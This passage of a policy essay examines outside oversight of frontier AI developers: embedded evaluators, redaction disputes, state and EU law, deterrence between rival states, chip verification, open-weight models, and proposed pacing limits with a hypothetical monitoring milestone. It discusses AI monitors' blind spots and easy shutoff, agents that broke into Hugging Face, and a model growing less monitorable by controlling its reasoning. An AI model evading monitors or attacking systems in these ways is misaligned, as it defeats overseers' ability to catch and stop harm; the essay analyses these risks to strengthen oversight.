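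The developers' fears have some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but evaluators who hold several developers' secrets would be an attractive target.

### Who pays the evaluator?

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

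On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions, under which AI companies can't own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A severe report could therefore damage Accenture's sales as well as its client's reputation. Anthropic justifies the choice by saying that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. That experience could help Faculty judge the monitoring of customers' agents, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

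METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But AFP reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties are a reason to want a second evaluator with different ties, though they are a weaker link than direct payment would be.

Independent funding is also scarce. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, while Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest an average of at least $400 million a year.

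With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and somebody else would choose and pay the evaluators. There is good evidence for this approach from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment in which auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central pool and subject to random checks on their work. Their reports became more accurate, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the quality of an AI monitor, but evaluators hired by developers have the same incentive to please their clients.

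### Who decides what the evaluator can publish?

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports. By 15 October, Anthropic had agreed that it couldn't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

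The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a developer can influence a report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information, and the investigators edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

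METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped some of their judgements about what to write and redact. An evaluator that needs another invitation has a reason to be gentle, even if it is unpaid. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access.

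Redaction was a bigger problem in METR's November report on the acceleration of AI development at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes a warning from METR that the published version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

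That is a serious argument, and a similar one applies to monitors, because a detailed list of a monitor's blind spots would help anyone trying to evade it. But the public then has to trust the evaluator. METR itself thinks people have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, according to the German text of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. A developer could reduce this problem by showing the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, who could then say whether the first evaluator's conclusions follow from it.

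### METR's verdict on Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report are the closest thing to an outside judgment on whether a leading developer's monitoring is good enough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing.

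Besides the slow human review described earlier, they pointed to areas with less monitoring and simple ways to switch monitoring off, Diario TI reports. These weaknesses fit their view that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is compatible with this. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have an unknown, severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. But if a model did have such a misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

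The reason for the low risk matters a great deal for later models. As a simplification, write the risk as

risk = P(model is able to cause a catastrophe) × P(it tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries).

If the risk from a model is low only because the model's abilities are limited, it can rise sharply with the next release, even if the monitors work as well as before. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards would fail half the time. If the next model has a 20% chance and is just as likely to try, the risk rises twentyfold. To keep the risk the same, the developer would have to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 50% to 2.5%.

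METR's other review suggests that the change may be close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If models' time horizons double every four months, they would have nearly doubled by then. An evaluator can therefore judge July's models soundly and still tell the public little about the models in use in November.

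Developers' own evidence can also be weak. For an earlier report, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the work of an entry-level researcher. Most of the relevant tests were too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An outside reviewer can expose such weaknesses only if the developer shares its evidence.

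### Developers under enforceable law

Voluntary inspection doesn't cover a developer that refuses it. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It is one page long and, as Reuters notes, doesn't specify how the independent reviews should work.

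The laws are more demanding, but they concentrate on testing, disclosure and incident reports:

| Rule | When it applies | What it asks of the largest developers | Does it require AI monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the models | No |
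| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |

The EU AI Act comes closest to compulsory inspection. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can demand documents about such a model, ask for access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to ask how a developer monitors its agents.

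However, the Act mostly concerns models that developers place on the European market. It may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the research model behind OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack. The Act also requires that people be able to supervise high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but this requirement does not call for supervision by another AI. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

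California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report a critical incident if a model deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. But the law doesn't set any standard that the monitor must meet.

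Incident reporting can hide poor monitoring when nobody checks the monitors. In both California and New York, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that took seven months to notice a break-in, as Anthropic did in one case, could still report it on time. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year and report every one they detect. If one detects nine and the other detects one, the developer with the worse monitor looks nine times safer. A regulator would need to test the monitors, for example with planted attacks, before it could use the number of reports to compare companies.

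California lawmakers have also considered who should do the checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm the models caused. That would have given developers a reason to let outsiders check their models, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, also from 2025, would have created a register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would have required developers to run AI monitors.

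Securities law gives a company that sells shares to the American public a reason to be candid about its monitoring in its registration documents, because it can be liable to investors for materially false statements there. In its filing of 26 October, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. However, an investor warning like this doesn't identify which deployments are uncovered, and companies that stay private don't have to publish one.

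The American state laws may not last in their present form. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law. He found the draft stronger than an existing federal proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. A federal law could be better for monitoring than the state laws if it gave inspectors a right of entry, but it could also remove duties that state laws impose without replacing them.

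### Rival states

Regulators in China and the West cannot inspect laboratories in each other's countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposed that states could instead restrain each other with threats, an arrangement it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

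The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could dominate the others. Rival states know this, so they watch each other's progress. If one state seems close to such control, the others will sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and later perhaps with missiles. That threat should deter every state from trying. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds.

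The threat works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that they can, for four reasons:

- Chips and data centres are visible but may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because better algorithms had made it cheap.
- A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence services can recognise it and governments can respond.
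- Many laboratories work at many sites, and at least a dozen in the United States alone were developing frontier models.
- Spying can itself cause a crisis, especially since a spy who monitors a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

A rival watching a dozen laboratories also has a dozen chances to wrongly conclude that one is about to achieve superintelligence. If the chance of this error is 5% per laboratory in a given year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²).

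A frightened state might act on such an alarm even if it thought the alarm was probably false. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, L the loss from letting a real one succeed, and C the cost of attacking a harmless project. Leaving aside the cost of a justified attack, attacking looks better than waiting when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L).

If a state considers domination by a rival nine times as bad as a needless attack, it attacks once the probability that a project threatens such domination passes 10%. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat.

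The objection has some good replies. Observation doesn't have to be perfect to deter, because a government may hold back if it merely fears that a rival will find out. Frontier training still needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. AI Frontiers itself describes security at American laboratories as "shockingly lax", so China may be able to see much of what happens in them. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which anyone can then test. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and hope that AI will eventually help with verification.

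These replies make deterrence more plausible as a way to prevent a sudden bid for dominance, but they help much less with monitoring. Satellite photographs can show a data centre's cooling towers, but not whether a monitor covers the agents inside or whether anyone responds to its alerts. A country could also cause serious harm with badly monitored agents without trying to dominate anyone. A cyberattack meant to slow a rival's project might also disable its monitors.

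### Checking how chips are used

Inspectors could learn more with the other state's cooperation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes one method. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would take a sample of chips, check their fingerprints against the record, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm the record was genuine. States would also track chips from the factory so inspectors would know how many to look for.

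Inspectors can reduce the work by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre were used for secret training. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,000 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But they have no chance of doing so if the secret training takes place in an undeclared building, because their sample won't include any chips from it.

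The method checks what a developer trained, but not how well the developer monitors the resulting system. In principle, inspectors could extend it to monitoring by choosing a random sample of an agent's past sessions, rerunning the monitor on them, and checking that its verdicts match the developer's log. This would reveal whether a company had described a monitor but never switched it on. But it would also expose customers' data and the monitor's weaknesses to the inspectors, which rival states would be reluctant to accept. Even if the verdicts matched, inspectors wouldn't know whether anyone had acted on them.

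The United States and China have started more modest talks. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments planned another exchange by November.

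An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital during a test, Washington could use the channel to explain that this wasn't a deliberate attack. But it couldn't do so until the company had discovered that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI took about nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

### Models that anyone can download

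Open-weight models are the hardest case because there is no longer a single developer to inspect. A developer can monitor agents on computers it controls because their actions and reasoning pass through its systems. When someone downloads a model's parameters and runs it elsewhere, the developer receives no logs and can't stop the model's actions. The new user can also retrain the model to undo its safety training.

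The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore determines how long defenders have to prepare. Epoch AI's general measure put the lag at about four months in May 2026, and AISI estimates four to seven months for hacking tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if AISI's range still holds, open-weight models with similar hacking skills should arrive between January and April 2027.

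That forecast is rough. The lag is an average, and open-weight models may catch up sooner in some skills than in others. Developers may also decide not to publish a model that can break into well-defended systems. But defenders outside the leading companies may lose some of that time, because they first have to learn what the closed model can do.

A few months can still make a big difference. Suppose a company fixes half of its remaining security flaws every two months. It would have 25% left after four months and about 9% after seven. If it waited for the open-weight model to appear before starting, it would still have all of them when the new attackers arrived. In the meantime, closed models can find flaws for defenders to fix, as long as their developers give enough defenders access.

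Hosting and cloud companies can also monitor an open-weight model in use. Many people run large models through a hosting company, which can read the model's actions and chain of thought much as the original developer would. A cloud company that only rents out chips sees less, but it knows who is paying, how many chips they use and which outside machines those chips contact. If a customer's servers suddenly start probing thousands of hospital networks, the company can cut off the servers without knowing which model is responsible.

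Targets can watch their own systems regardless of who built the attacking model, and Hugging Face knew about the July break-in before OpenAI did. But a small hospital can't afford the defences of a large bank. Hosting and cloud companies can protect many targets at once, so it makes sense to ask them to watch for attacks too. An attacker who owns enough chips can avoid these companies, leaving the target with only its own defences.

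## Could developers agree to wait until monitoring catches up?

Developers could agree to wait, but as of early December 2026, no group of them seems to have accepted a common limit. OpenAI had proposed one without saying where to set it, and several of its rivals also said they wanted to slow down, so a lack of interest isn't the main obstacle. Each developer also needs some reason to believe the others will keep their word.

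### When is waiting worth it?

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI companies increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but any company that slowed down alone would be at too great a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, they end up worse off than if both had waited.

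Suppose two developers each decide whether to wait for better monitors or race ahead without them. Without a disaster, each earns 6 if they make the same choice, but if only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. A disaster would leave both with nothing, and its chance is 10% if one developer races and 20% if both do. A developer that races alone therefore expects to earn 10 × 0.9, or 9. The table's "low risk" column gives a developer's expected earnings in each situation.

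| What happens | Low risk | High risk | Low risk, cheating found in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races, its rival waits | 9 | 5 | 5.2 |
| It waits, its rival races | 1.8 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Both race | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

When the risk is low, a developer whose rival waits gets a payoff of 9 by racing and 6 by waiting. If the rival races, it gets 4.8 by racing and 1.8 by waiting. So both race and get 4.8 each, although each would have gotten 6 if both had waited.

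A shared fear of disaster can make waiting the better choice. In the "high risk" column, the chance of disaster is 50% if one developer races and 60% if both do. Racing against a rival that waits is now worth only 5, so a developer that trusts its rival will wait. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice. With these numbers, a developer gains by breaking the agreement only if it thinks the risk from racing alone is below 40%. Both developers have to believe the risk is higher than that. If one thinks it is 10%, that developer will race, and the other will race in response.

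Verification can also make waiting the better choice, even when the risk is low. In the last column, the developers agree to wait for a year, but an inspector discovers any cheating after a month, and the other developer then starts racing too. The cheater gets one month of advantage followed by eleven months of ordinary racing, which is worth (9 + 11 × 4.8)/12, or about 5.2, so waiting is better. Cheating is the better choice if it stays hidden for more than about three and a half months.

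Verification also reduces how much the developers need to trust each other. In the high-risk case without inspection, a developer should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to wait. With inspection after a month, 23% is enough, because a developer whose rival cheats loses only a month.

These numbers are invented, and real developers have more than one rival. But the developers that called for a slowdown in 2026 asked for much the same two things, a shared view of the danger and a way to check on each other.

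### From a request for tools to a plan

In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage (The Next Web, *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company as saying that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries".

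Employees made a more modest request in a 28 July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki and Dario Amodei.

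The letter asked governments and companies to prepare the means of slowing down, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories reasoned that no company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Some in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that followed in August, Fortune (2026) reported, though both companies that paused also had recent break-ins to react to.

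A fuller plan came in September from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he doesn't mean halting training. He means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer lets embedded evaluators work inside the company, so that others can verify its promises.
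2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step was the easiest to take alone. The other two depend on it because inspection makes a promise to wait believable.

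Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act or deceive well enough for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable account of what the extra time would be for, but it doesn't include a way for developers to decide when to stop waiting.

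### Pachocki's limit

Pachocki's "Perplexity and Intelligence", which OpenAI published on 22 November, proposes that developers commit not to cross certain common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is the development of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Developers could then move on to the next limit, which would have its own milestone.

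Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models near the limit and what to disclose about them. By the time they first used a model, they would have tried to find the flaws in its safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

He would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Log-perplexity, the prediction error that OpenAI tracks, comes from the model's own probabilities. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on for N tokens, then

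log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A model that gave the right tokens probabilities of 90%, 50%, 50% and 25% would score 0.72, and a perfect predictor would score zero. The table below converts OpenAI's scores into the typical probability the model gave to the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI found or expects |
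|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | The start of groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Transformative abilities that nobody has identified yet |

The small last steps may be harder and more important than the earlier ones. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so no model's error can fall below some floor, and Pachocki doesn't know where that floor is. If it is 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about a fifth of the error that was still avoidable, and going from 0.70 to 0.68 would also remove a fifth. Developers negotiating over a limit could therefore have good reason to argue about the second decimal place.

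A developer can measure a model's perplexity during pretraining, so it could stop a run before the model crossed the limit. Developers often learn about a model's particular abilities much later. Limits on computing power would also apply before the model was finished, but they become less effective as developers learn to get more from the same chips. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power alone, but doubts it is exactly the right one. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural metric for setting limits, according to thezvi.

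Mint notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date. Agreeing on these is the hardest part of the negotiation. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on the market, and OpenAI had a better model in-house. A limit at 0.75 might require OpenAI to stop almost immediately, while a limit at 0.65 might allow much of the progress that worries him.

### What the score misses

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure. The most serious is that it leaves out what a model learns after pretraining. As thezvi observes, GPT-5.2 is only slightly better on OpenAI's chart than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In those years OpenAI introduced its reasoning models and coding agents. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4, it would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released before the end of 2025.

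A limit on perplexity alone could make monitoring harder. Developers who couldn't improve pretraining further would have a strong incentive to put their effort into reinforcement learning, whose effects perplexity doesn't measure. GPT-6 Astra became so good at controlling its own reasoning during that stage. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal therefore need to include tests of what the finished model can do and how well monitors can read it.

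Comparing developers is also difficult because log-perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total error of 240. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 240 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. If the other's cuts it into 300, its log-perplexity is 0.80. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is roughly the difference between GPT-3.5 and models with transformative hacking skills.

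Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the error by the number of bytes instead. Both models then get the same score, about 0.35 bits per byte. OpenAI's chart may have a related problem, because OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the chart could understate later progress.

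OpenAI took its figures from tests on its own internal code, because those are the numbers it relies on most. A model could be excellent at biology and still predict that code poorly. OpenAI also had little held-out data, meaning text that the models didn't see in training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies risks from AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

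PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers warned that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. This matters a lot when choosing between two models, but less when setting a limit, which only requires the score to fall as models become more dangerous.

Once a limit is in force, developers will also have a new reason to cheat. They normally want good scores, but a developer close to the limit would want its model to look worse than it is. It could choose test data on which the model does poorly. Outsiders could prevent this by choosing the data themselves and keeping it secret until the test. An embedded evaluator could then run the test inside the company, so the model and its architecture could stay there.

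### Who has responded?

Microsoft responded that its MAI-2 Base model scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, which Suleyman considers about as good as the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its test data. Suleyman calls this a special case, and to make such comparisons, other developers would need data that no single company owns.

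Anthropic hasn't published its figures. It has said it prefers to measure capabilities directly, but thezvi complains that it hasn't named a concrete alternative. Its silence may have a legal reason. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November and is in a quiet period until 14 December. Until then, publishing a new number about its models could lead to claims that its registration documents left out something important.

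The company did respond to the broader question of pacing. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American law should require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, put speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pace the frontier as a whole. According to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, pacing the frontier would mean "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to Pachocki's idea, but it would be legally binding and use a different measure.

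Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei suggests a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. If a developer needed three months to build an adequate monitor for each new model, a 90-day wait would be roughly long enough. But the developer could still use the new model for other work during the wait.

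Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Unlike most earlier pauses, this one didn't follow a particular incident. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safety, monitoring and related work, and that smaller-scale research was continuing. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day, so investors evidently didn't expect a six-week delay to seriously harm the company.

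A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Altman had already called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. So the two companies agree that there should be a limit, but not yet on what it should measure.

Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers don't appear to have published comparable scores or accepted Pachocki's limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported Amodei's first essay. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

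Mark Zuckerberg is more sceptical. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that in September he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold a model back without an agreement. But Zuckerberg and Musk both have the release of finished models in mind, and a delayed launch wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were running on a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

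### What would a monitoring milestone have to measure?

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a kind of tool, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, and a developer could build one that doesn't work well. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

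Developers already have tests of how readable a model's reasoning is, such as those in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). But reasoning can be readable without being monitored, so a useful milestone would also have to test how much of it is monitored and how quickly.

Here is one hypothetical version. Before a developer may train past the limit, outside testers attack its systems using its newest model, with methods that the people who built the monitors haven't seen. The developer has to meet three standards:

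- Coverage: monitors examine at least 99% of what its agents do, including in training and in safety tests.
- Detection: monitors flag at least 95% of the attacks they examine, and no more than one in 1,000 ordinary sessions.
- Delay: someone, or an automatic system, stops at least 95% of the flagged attacks within ten minutes, at any hour of the week.

The cap on false alarms is necessary because a monitor that flagged everything would otherwise pass. Multiplying the other three figures gives the share of attacks that the developer stops in time:

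| | Coverage | Detection | Stopped in time | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just meets the milestone | 99% | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| Better monitors, but staff read alerts only in working hours | 99.9% | 99% | 24% | 24% |
| Good monitors, but a tenth of activity bypasses them | 90% | 95% | 95% | 81% |

A test that measured only detection would rank the developer in the second row first, although it stops the fewest attacks.

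To be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 95% of such attacks, the testers would have to see it catch 59 out of 59, or 150 out of 153. Writing that many attacks is feasible if AI helps, but people should check that they aren't all variations on one idea.

Even this milestone may be too easy to meet. If a model made ten serious attempts at harm in a year, and each had an independent 89% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 31%. The milestone would be enough only for models that rarely attempt harm, or whose attempts other defences could contain. Developers would have to set it according to how much damage a single missed attempt could do.

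A harder problem is that the milestone has to show that monitors will work on a model nobody has built yet. Astra was less monitorable than the model before it, and the next model may be less monitorable again. Testers could allow for this by requiring monitors to pass with a handicap, such as having no access to the chain of thought or being built on an older model. A monitor that passes with a handicap has some margin for the next generation, though nobody knows how much it needs.

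Developers would also have to decide whose monitoring counts. Pachocki writes of "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior", which could mean the whole field's ability. Under that reading, a careless developer could cross the limit because a careful one had built a good monitor. If each developer had to pass with its own monitoring systems, it would need good monitors to train its next model. That would give it a commercial reason to build them, which the race doesn't otherwise provide. It might also make the best developers less willing to share their methods, so the agreement should probably require sharing.

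### Doesn't defence need stronger models soon?

Pachocki calls the need for defense the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and people will need powerful AI to secure those systems, stop rogue agents and invent new protections. Defenders may fall behind if developers wait and attackers don't.

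His own reply is that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A more specific reply is that an agreement not to train past a limit would still let developers use the models they already have, and those models can find flaws faster than most organisations can repair them. Another is that defence is one of the most dangerous uses for an unmonitored model, because an agent that repairs a hospital's network needs much the same access as an agent that attacks it.

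The argument against waiting is stronger when the attackers are outside the agreement. If models that anyone can download remain four to seven months behind the best closed ones, a wait of that length would eliminate the defenders' advantage. Developers could make better use of a short wait by giving more defenders access to their best existing models first.

### Wouldn't everyone else catch up?

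Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic's six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. An agreement among American developers to wait for a year could use up their entire lead.

Amodei wants to protect the lead while slowing down. He would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, prevent the theft of models, and stop other companies from training models on the outputs of American ones without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts above all that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further by themselves. That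 seems plausible, because copying a leader is easier than replacing it, but it would be risky to be wrong about this.

These protections also make Amodei's third step harder. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's first essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China has little reason to accept a limit from a country that is trying to deny it the chips to reach that limit.

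Developers could add a clause to the agreement that lifts the limit if a developer that hasn't signed comes too close to it. They could at least measure the outsiders that publish their models, since anyone with the test data could score those models in bits per byte. The clause would make joining safer, because signatories wouldn't have to keep to the limit while a rival overtook them. But it would also let the least careful developer determine when the others resume racing.

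### Competition law and the White House

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements usually harm customers. An agreement not to train better models could look like one of these, whatever its purpose. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

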